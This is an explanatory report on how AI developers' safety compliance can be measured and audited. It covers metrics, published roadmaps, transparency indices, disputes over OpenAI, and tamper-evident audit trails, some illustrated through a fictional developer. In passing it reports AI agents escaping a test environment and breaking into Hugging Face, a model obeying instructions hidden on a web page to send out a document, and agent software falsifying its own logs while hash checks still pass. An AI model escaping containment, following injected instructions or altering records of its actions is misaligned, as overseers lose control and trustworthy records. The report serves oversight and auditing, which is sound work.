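Companies like to count documents and training sessions because the numbers are easy to collect and almost always go up. Larkfield could have written 40 new policies and trained every engineer in them, and the senior manager could still have overridden the check in November. Counting training sessions is better than nothing, since staff can't follow a procedure they have never heard of, but the count is weak evidence of whether they followed it.

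An overall compliance percentage can hide the failure that readers most need to know about. A developer with 20 duties might meet 19 of them, including posting a contact address and updating a web page on time, but fail to hold back a model that gives real help with biological weapons. It would score 95 per cent, the same as a company that held back the dangerous model and only forgot to update the web page.

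Weighting the duties helps a little, but the company would probably choose the weights. It is safer to report the vital duties one by one and leave them out of any average. Marino and Lane (2026) make a related point about software that checks and repairs compliance automatically. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, they argue that a single score doesn't show where repairs should start, and that a finding should identify both the provision and what breaches it, such as a particular dataset.

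Even a good count of activity doesn't measure whether the activity worked. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions in its foreword that defenders used the company's model, Claude, to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Users become safer only when someone fixes the flaws, and we can't tell from this count how many were fixed. Larkfield's count of 57 reviews has the same weakness, because a reviewer who signs after four minutes counts as much as one who spends a week and finds a serious problem.

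Progress is hard to measure by results, partly because the most important results are rare. Larkfield caused no catastrophe in 2025, when it reviewed 60 per cent of its releases, or in 2026, when it reviewed 95 per cent, so a count of catastrophes would show no progress. Smaller incidents are more common, but the number reported also depends on how hard a company looks for them, so a developer that improves its monitoring may report more incidents while becoming safer. A good result may also be due more to luck or another company's safeguards than to the control that the developer wants credit for.

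Kim and colleagues want assessors to look at both process and outcomes because each alone gives an incomplete picture, though they do not claim to show that a better process causes better outcomes. Larkfield could also test the control directly by planting known errors in ten risk assessments and counting how many its reviewers catch. This would measure whether reviewers notice problems without waiting for a disaster, although real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

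Some published measures fall between counting a company's activities and measuring harm. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well the company oversees the actions of AI agents on its systems, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. This measure should be more informative than a count of oversight policies, but agents can still do harm while someone is watching them.

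### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, which it last revised on 19 October 2026. The roadmap is part of the company's voluntary safety policy, and a separate framework covers its legal duties, but progress on the goals raises the same measurement problems as progress on legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as current on 2 December, calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments" and says the company will openly grade its progress.

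It has started to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is an archive of former goals, with their wording, target dates and outcomes.

| Former goal | Target date | Outcome that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
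| Publish a set of policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Considered complete as of 8 July |
| Finish the first phase of one security project and a prototype for the other | First phase moved from 15 May to 30 September 2026; prototype 30 September | First "broadly achieved" in substance, second "broadly achieved" in full |
| Beat outside hackers at finding ways past safety filters | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
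| Check training and models against Claude's constitution, its statement of principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |

The goal on safety filters comes closest to a proper progress item. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its filters, and in February it promised to build an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together. In October it reported a comparison on eight questions and three generations of filters. The new automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. This measures results, with a baseline and a test that Anthropic chose in advance. However, the comparison covered only biological weapons, while the goal also mentioned chemical ones. Anthropic also judged the outcome itself and has not yet published the fuller account it plans.

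Other goals are harder to grade. The data retention goal required only a document. Anthropic finished it early and then decided not to set a new dated goal, saying that it had a major project under way and that other internal processes would keep the work moving. "Completed" is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the company now retains data more safely. The entry for the policy proposals is dated a week after the target and doesn't give their publication date, so readers of the archive can't tell whether they were on time.

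The constitution goal is the most awkward case. Anthropic says that it kept the public constitution up to date but tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date. "Partly met" would be a fairer label than "retired", though Anthropic's explanation is candid enough for readers to work this out. Under Anthropic's policy, its regular risk reports will cover roadmap changes and missed goals, so the next report should discuss this goal.

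There is a reasonable case for letting companies change their goals. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says he felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The delayed security project is a good example of a change made openly. Anthropic announced the new date ten days before the old deadline and explained that it wanted to put staff and money into broader security improvements first. In July it also logged a small correction to the project's date, which the page had shown as 15 September instead of 30 September. The May version of the page does contain the wrong date, so an outsider with a saved copy can check the log.

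But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that it could at least commit to minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap. Anthropic does plan to commission an outside review of its compliance with the policy about once a year, but the review will cover procedures rather than substantive outcomes. A reviewer might confirm that Anthropic published its grades but not assess whether a grade of "broadly achieved" was fair.

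Five goals remain open, and some are worded in ways that will make them hard to fail. By July 2027 Anthropic aims to make "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, which could mean 60 per cent or 90. By 15 January 2027 it will publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. The published goals also have no named owners, although the policy makes one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the policy as a whole.

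The roadmap also has a deadline that depends on an event. Anthropic expected to have achieved most of its goals by the time AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had met its threshold for this in AI research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Two of its goals, automated investigation of attacks and central records of its AI development, were still open with a target of 1 January 2027. Whether they were late depends on which statement marks the event. Anthropic could have avoided the ambiguity by making them due on 1 January or on the day it declared the threshold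 met, whichever came first.

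## What AI companies report now and how much of it can be checked

Anyone can compare the old goals in Anthropic's roadmap with the outcomes the company reported. Developers also describe their safety work in frameworks, system cards, risk reports, confidential summaries for regulators, and answers to an international questionnaire. Outsiders can read most of these documents but rarely see the records behind them.

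### The documents and their readers

Regulators, customers, journalists and the developer's own staff read a developer's frontier AI framework. An outsider can save a copy and compare it with the next version to see which promises changed. Apart from any redactions, the text is good evidence of what the developer promised, but it provides almost none about what the developer did.

System cards can double as transparency reports. Customers and researchers read them for test results, most of which come from the developer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who ran 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal. There were few outside evaluators, and some received funding from the developers they helped evaluate. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, likewise describes risk assessment under the frameworks as internal teams' work that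 third parties can support.

An outsider can sometimes repeat a test on the released model. A different result wouldn't prove the reported result wrong, because the developer may have updated the model since its own test or run that test on a version without safeguards.

In a risk report, a developer argues how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic publishes its own, so outsiders can examine the argument but have to trust the company for most of the facts. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the published version leaves out some supporting context without publicly indicating each omission.

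State officials receive the summaries of risk from internal models, and the EU's AI Office receives the full model reports. Outsiders normally see neither. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviews 13 organisations, warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. Even where the secrecy is justified, officials who receive only a summary rely on the developer's word until they ask for the underlying records.

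The questionnaire comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large economies began in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the questionnaire and publishes the answers. The 39 questions cover subjects from risk assessment to security, and participation is voluntary. By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports, nine of them Japanese and seven American.

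These reports are hard to compare because they differ in length, from 9 to 60 pages, and in scope. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 organisations wrote about the whole company, one mainly about specific models, and ten about both. If one company describes its testing policy and another describes the tests it ran on one model, readers can't tell which tests more. Bogen and colleagues also surveyed people in the field, received 110 responses, and found uncertainty about who the reports are for. They think the open format has attracted a wider range of organisations, but they want stronger verification of the answers. About a third of the reports link extensively to other sources, but those links help an outsider only if they lead to evidence rather than to another description by the same company.

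### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises that the first seven companies made, including testing models before release and protecting unreleased model weights. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out from public documents.

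The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments. It is hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to "advance privacy".

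The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 76.7 per cent. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.3 per cent.

Companies scored best on helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92.2 per cent. Many got full marks because they made no models that generate images or sound. The eight that did averaged 83.9 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

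The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study's abstract gives an average of 17 per cent and its results section gives 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure matches the individual companies' scores.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public documentation. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, as would a company that left its weights on an open server. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything. Some signatories developed few or no models but still seem to have lost marks for not describing how they protected model weights.

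There are also good reasons to keep security details private. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats. Their reply is fair when a company discloses only that such a programme exists, since this helps an attacker little.

High scores need similar caution, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if a company also undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores therefore measure how much each company had documented, which is only loosely related to how well it kept its promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could narrow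 this gap by reporting, six months after making each commitment, what they had done about it.

### Transparency indices and scores for frameworks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

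The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year and Mistral's fell 37, but Amazon's fell only 2. Wan and colleagues had changed the indicators and added companies, so the decline can't all be attributed to growing secrecy. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, just as Larkfield's release figures under two different definitions are not.

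A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into the index. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from information that companies first disclosed in reports they prepared for the researchers. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, which a reader can confirm without the index.

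Training compute, which the legal thresholds depend on, was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. They disclosed more in their system cards, where most published test results, but they often explained their methods too briefly for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of a good score came from questions the model had already seen.

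The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, regularly assesses the safety commitments of nine leading AI companies. In 2026 it warned that many were quietly retreating from those commitments, the public broadcaster KQED reported. When a commitment is in a published framework, outsiders can check such a warning by comparing the old and new wording.

### Responses to outside evaluations

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public signs that developers act when outside evaluators find something dangerous in their models. Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, including 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate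 a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company adopted a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. The researchers could document some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

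This doesn't show that developers ignored 154 dangers. A developer that fixed a flaw within a day but didn't say who found it would count as not responding. Developers have probably made some fixes like this, since they have fixed problems that government testers found before release. A developer may also have tested a finding and concluded that it was wrong.

Even so, the 86 per cent figure is useful evidence about reporting, because it shows how rarely an outsider can trace a finding to a repair. A developer could make this much easier by publishing a list of findings, each with a number, a decision, a date and a retest result. It could withhold the technical details of an unfixed flaw and still disclose that the finding remained open. Casper and colleagues favour formal mechanisms for response and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as drugs, transport and finance.

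### Three disputes about OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, required safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before launch. In its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold for that classification.

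OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the rule. The company said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (Fortune, 2026). It also called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report released with the model. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the question.

Two internal records could have settled most of this: a dated note showing how OpenAI interpreted the rule before it decided to launch, and its assessment of how long the model could work on its own. Without the note, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had always read the rule this way or chose the reading that let the launch go ahead. In July, Fortune (2026) reported experts' doubts about whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for models it used internally on a large scale.

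The Midas Project made a second accusation in September. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, a separate document called the Frontier Governance Framework. It says OpenAI will assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three for each risk. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the next three major releases, from GPT-5.6 preview to GPT-6 Astra, mentioned no tiers.

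OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit with regulatory requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the three system cards, but the cards don't show whether OpenAI ever assigned them. If OpenAI has a tier assignment for each model, dated before launch, it did the assessment it promised, and the dispute is only about what it had to publish. Without such records, it will have much more trouble showing that it followed its framework.

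The third dispute has reached court, though on different legal grounds. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to disclose the incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training.

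On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

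OpenAI's spokesperson said California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He described its work since the Hugging Face attack as "extensive and transparent", including detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has yet to rule on the state's allegations.

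The two incident counts may not conflict. OpenAI might have counted every small escape for the investigators and only the serious ones for the public. An incident log with a fixed definition of "loss of control" would show whether it counted them differently, but even that log could be incomplete. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. An auditor who read OpenAI's incident log before then would not have found the most serious incident there, and would also have needed the testing environment's network records.

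### Who can confirm which claims

Outsiders can confirm claims about what a developer has published, and they can test its released models. A regulator can also confirm what the developer filed and when, and may be able to demand internal records. Many claims about conduct can't be confirmed by outsiders or the regulator until the developer opens its records, either voluntarily or because someone compels it to.

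| Claim | Who can confirm it now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The framework contained a certain promise on a certain date | Anyone | Saved copies of each version |
| The system card appeared by launch and covers every required subject | Anyone | The card and the launch date |
| The released model performs as the card says | Anyone with access to the model, but only roughly | Repeated tests |
| The developer sent its summary of internal risks on time | The regulator that received it | The filing |
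| The developer reported an incident within the deadline | A regulator that can also obtain internal records | The filing, messages and incident tickets |
| A manager approved the risk review before launch | Nobody outside, unless the developer shares the record or has to hand it over | The signed review and deployment records |
| The developer repaired a flaw it has not discussed publicly | Nobody outside, with the same exception | The change record and a retest |
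| The list of incidents, internal models or failed tests is complete | Nobody outside, and a subpoena may not be enough | Records from several separate systems |

A regulator with the power to demand records may still not get them. California subpoenaed OpenAI before suing it, and complains that it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages, without details of all the incidents the company knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

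## How the audit trail is kept

Regulators and auditors can only obtain records that exist, so a developer has to record each event as it happens and then protect the record from changes. On Monday 18 May 2026, Larkfield, the fictional developer, launched a new model with a web-browsing tool. This was one of the 57 releases that had a signed review in time.

### The records of one release

| Record | What it must contain | What it links to |
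|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fingerprints of the weights and of the settings customers will get; versions of the training code and data | Release number |
| Evaluation | Test version, tools, attempts allowed, safeguards on or off, and the raw output of every task | Fingerprint of the model |
| Risk assessment | Dangers considered, thresholds, safeguards and remaining doubts | Evaluation results; framework version |
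| Objection | What someone objected to and when, who answered, and what they did about it | Version of the risk assessment |
| Sign-off | Reviewer's name and authority, decision, reasons, conditions and time | Fingerprints of the model and the risk assessment |
| Deployment | What the system loaded, when, and for which customers | Fingerprint of the model; review number |
| Incident | Who learned what and when, how staff classified it and why, the repair and the retest | Deployment entry |

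Larkfield identifies each model by a fingerprint of its weights, a short number that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anything in the file does. A name like "the May model" would be too vague, since engineers may train several candidates under one name. Larkfield also fingerprints the settings, because someone could switch off a safety filter without changing the weights.

Before launch, Larkfield gave the model 300 tasks to see whether it could break into computer networks. The model solved 78 of them (26 per cent), well below the 40 per cent at which Larkfield's framework calls for stronger safeguards. But a tester who read the raw output found that the test computer had crashed during 40 tasks and that the software had counted each crash as a failure. She objected on 12 May. Larkfield reran the 40 tasks, the model solved 12 of them, and the score rose to 90 out of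 300 (30 per cent).

The objection should stay in the file, even though a company lawyer might prefer to leave it out because the release could still go ahead. Without the objection, an auditor who found two scores for the same test might suspect that staff had picked the one they liked, and would have no evidence that anyone had read the results critically. Larkfield keeps both versions of the risk assessment for the same reason.

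The authorised reviewer signed on Friday 15 May at 16:10, and the launch followed on Monday at 09:00. The signature identifies the model by its fingerprint, so if engineers had retrained the model over the weekend, the deployment system would have found a mismatch and blocked the launch. A click on "confirm" is weak evidence of approval if nobody can tell what the person was approving. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the firm's policy required a prior approval that named the recipient and the exact attachment, and the server that issues approvals had no record of one.

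On 3 June a customer reported that the model had obeyed instructions hidden on a web page and sent a document to a stranger. Because the incident record links to the deployment entry, staff could find within minutes which version was running, which tests it had passed and who had approved it. Companies often can't trace an incident this way. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's evidence is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

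Their remedy is to give every event the same basic fields: an identifier, a time, the person or system responsible, the type of event, and the model, dataset and deployment it concerns. They treat approvals and waivers as events too, with the same fields as a training run. Software can then enforce a rule such as "no deployment without an earlier approval", which is Larkfield's duty almost word for word. The trail records the order of events but not their causes, so someone still has to work out why the model followed the instructions on the web page.

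### Making changes detectable

Larkfield's manager might later want to change the signature of 15 May. Ordinary databases allow this, and an administrator can often erase the traces. Tamper-evident logging lets others detect such changes, though it doesn't prevent them. It works in five steps.

**Hashing each record.** Larkfield's fingerprints are cryptographic hashes. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte number. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different number. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

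In a hash chain, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the computer hashes the two together. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and anyone who recalculates the chain can see the break. But someone who controls the whole log can alter entry 500 and recalculate every later hash in seconds, and the forged chain will pass the same check.

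Checking a single record in a chain is also awkward, because the auditor needs every record after it. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. Suppose Larkfield's log has 1,000,000 entries. The tree has 20 levels, since 20 doublings give 1,048,576. To prove that the sign-off is in the log, Larkfield gives the auditor the sign-off and one hash for each level. The auditor hashes the sign-off, combines the result with the first of the 20 hashes, hashes again, and repeats this with the remaining hashes. If the final hash matches the root, the sign-off is in the log.

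At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and she sees none of the other 999,999 records. Doubling the log adds one more hash. Browsers already use this method to check website certificates. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof. A similar calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

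Larkfield could set its own clocks back, so it sends the hash to a trusted outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. This proves that the record existed by then, but not that the event it records happened when Larkfield says it did.

**An outsider holds the root.** Every night Larkfield sends the latest root to its auditor, who learns nothing about the log's contents from those 32 bytes. After that, Larkfield can't rewrite the log without producing a root that differs from the auditor's copy. A regulator or a public log could also hold the root, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that uses a blockchain.

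Larkfield's late review in March shows how this exposes backdating. If the manager who signed on 16 March had dated his signature 13 March, the day before the launch, Larkfield would have had to prove that the signature was in the log by that night. It could not have done so, because the auditor already held the root for 13 March and no set of hashes would have led from the signature to that root. A developer can still change entries made since it last lodged its root, so lodging once a year gives much less protection than lodging every night.

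### A perfect seal on a false record

A hash shows that a record hasn't changed since the developer lodged it, but not that the record was accurate or that no other records are missing. If Larkfield's staff had typed 78 when the model solved 178 tasks, the hash would still have matched.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a program that runs an AI agent and also logs what the agent does. They made the program keep a hash chain and falsify its own log as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

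Logs can also be wrong without bad intent. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent, a widely used program of this kind, left tool calls out of its log because it rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66 per cent of records disappeared without warning when two processes wrote to the same log at once, and 31.32 per cent when eight did. A developer that runs thousands of tests in parallel should check for such losses before it looks for fraud.

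Careful reading doesn't help much either. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and asked AI models and people to spot the changes. One model flagged 85 per cent of the altered logs, but also 42 per cent of the untouched ones. The other two models flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent. The researchers deliberately made the changes hard to see, so readers might catch more of the changes made by a careless forger.

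A log alone can't show that it is complete. Two developers could have identical logs of 57 reviewed releases even if one of them also launched a 58th that it never logged. Anyone who reads only the logs must reach the same verdict on both. Zhao proves this and notes that one well-documented violation is enough to refute the claim that every release was reviewed, but confirming the claim takes evidence that would have exposed any unlogged release.

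### Guarding against omissions

The most basic safeguard is to have machines write the records. Larkfield's deployment system makes an entry whenever it loads a model for customers, so nobody has to remember to fill in a form. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents, with recorders at five points an agent must pass through to act, including every model call and tool use. The recorders are separate from the agents and keep their signing keys in protected hardware. But Larkfield can't capture everything this way. If the tester had raised her objection over lunch, no system would have logged it. Staff therefore need a way to file objections themselves, and the reviewer shouldn't be able to sign until someone has answered each one.

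Consecutive numbers make some omissions visible. If the log contains test runs 411, 412 and 414, an auditor will ask for number 413. Larkfield must assign the number when a run starts, not when it ends, or staff could abandon a run that was going badly and leave no gap. A test on a researcher's private machine would never get a number, because numbering only covers activity that passes through the numbered system. *HANSARD* acknowledges the same limit for its own recorders.

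To find activity that bypassed the system, Larkfield compares its log with records that someone else wrote. Staff have to check both that each release in the log happened and that each release in the outside records appears in the log. The second check tests whether the log is complete. The customised model that Larkfield supplied on 9 July never went through the deployment system, so staff could have found it only from the customer's invoice.

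Computing bills can also show whether tests or training runs are missing from the log. If a cloud provider charged Larkfield for nine long test runs on the May model and the log contains seven, two are missing. Those runs may have crashed, or somebody may have left them out because they disliked the results. A developer that owns its data centres receives no such bill. It could use records from the team that schedules its chips, but these are weaker evidence because that team also works for the developer.

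The *Hearsay* experiment suggests that these comparisons work well. Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the software under test and compared the two logs mechanically. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. This simple comparison did far better than intelligent readers who had only one log. None of the 16 agent programs examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the program.

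Larkfield must also separate the people who write records from those who can alter them. The head of model risk can add a sign-off but can't edit or delete one. The engineers who run the log storage can move and back up files but can't approve releases. To fake a sign-off, someone would need help from another team. The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, covers separation of duties and protection of audit records. The same separation should apply to AI agents, since an agent with an administrator's password could edit the log of its own actions.

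### How long the records last

The legal retention periods cover some of this trail for many years and some of it not at all.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least 10 years after the model reaches the EU market |
| EU Code of Practice | Records of serious incidents | At least 5 years |
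| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system reaches the market |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least 6 months |
| California, New York and Illinois | The full text behind any redaction in a published document | 5 years |
| Illinois | The unredacted audit report | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than frontier models as such. According to Zhao, the revised start dates for the logging duty are 2 December 2027 for most of these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Six months is a short time to keep an audit trail, because an auditor who comes each January might find that the logs from the previous spring are gone.

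The state laws have a larger gap. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act protects what a developer redacts from a published document, but it sets no retention period for the raw test results, objections and sign-offs behind that document. Neither do the California and Illinois laws. The version New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have made developers keep test records for as long as a model was deployed plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, but the amended act dropped this requirement. Illinois entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, but that right is of little use if the developer has already deleted them.

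Larkfield keeps the whole trail for ten years after launch, the longest fixed period in the table. When it deletes something, it logs the date, the rule it applied and who approved the deletion. An auditor can then tell routine deletion from the destruction of evidence.

### Reasons not to keep or share everything

A log that nobody can alter seems to conflict with data protection law. Under EU rules, companies should not keep personal data longer than they need it, and people can often demand that a company delete theirs. The usual solution is to keep the personal data outside the log and put only a hash inside. Larkfield can then delete the customer's document from its file on the June incident while the log still proves that a file existed and when. Hashing alone doesn't hide short or predictable text, because anyone could hash a list of likely names and look for a match. Larkfield therefore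 adds a long random number to each file before hashing it and deletes that number along with the file.

Companies need a similar arrangement with each other to protect trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a developer could give its customers a signed reference to a record, with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash. A hospital that buys access to the model could later ask an auditor to confirm that the reference matches the original record, and the hospital would not need to see the training data.

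Security is harder to reconcile with a complete trail. The raw output of a test for biological weapons may contain useful instructions for making one, and a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker. But the May release showed that a score without the raw output can be wrong. The developer has to keep the dangerous material and tightly restrict access to it, because deleting it would leave the auditor with only the score.

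Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. In American courts, a company that shows legal advice to an outside auditor may lose that protection, so lawyers will often want to withhold it. That is reasonable for the advice itself, but companies sometimes route an entire investigation through their lawyers, which leaves the auditor with nothing. Larkfield avoids this by keeping its timeline of the June incident separate from its lawyers' opinion on whether the incident was reportable. The opinion stays private, while the timeline, which records what staff knew and when, goes into the audit trail. The auditor needs only the timeline to check the reporting deadline.

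### Checking without copying

Auditors can read documents without taking them away. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes, but let developers require auditors to work on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking. A developer can set up a secure review room where the computers have no internet connection and can't export files. Brundage and colleagues suggest that for some material only part of the audit team should enter, under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the documents, but the auditor would have to rely on a summary she couldn't check against the originals.

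Under the accountants' standard, another experienced auditor must be able to follow the work from the first auditor's papers, which is difficult if she had to leave her notes in the review room. To make later checking possible, she can leave the notes in a sealed file at Larkfield and take away only the hash of the notes and of each document she read. If there is a dispute in three years, Larkfield must produce files that match those hashes. If a developer refuses to let even the hashes leave the room, it is probably protecting something other than its trade secrets.

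Tests pose a different difficulty, because the developer doesn't want to hand over its weights and the auditor doesn't want to reveal her questions, in case the developer trains the model to answer them. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, can keep both secret. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that such hardware can also produce remote attestation, a cryptographic proof that a particular program is running there unmodified.

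*Attestable Audits* (2025) combines these features. The developer loads its model into the protected area, and the auditor loads her questions and the program that scores the answers. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement of what it ran and the results, and this statement goes into a public registry. A reader can compare the model's fingerprint in the statement with the one in Larkfield's deployment entry. If they match, the developer can't have swapped in a safer model for the test.

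A prototype ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1, so the method is feasible, but it is still far from routine use on the largest models. Readers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Secure hardware doesn't fix a flawed test, either. Larkfield's scoring program counted crashes as failures, and the chip would have certified the resulting 26 per cent.

### Automated compliance

This record-keeping could be expensive, and the cost of compliance is one of the main arguments against regulating AI. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate about regulation, argue that AI will itself lower that cost. They expect AI agents to run safety tests, watch for incidents, draft transparency reports and correspond with regulators, perhaps faster and more reliably than people do.

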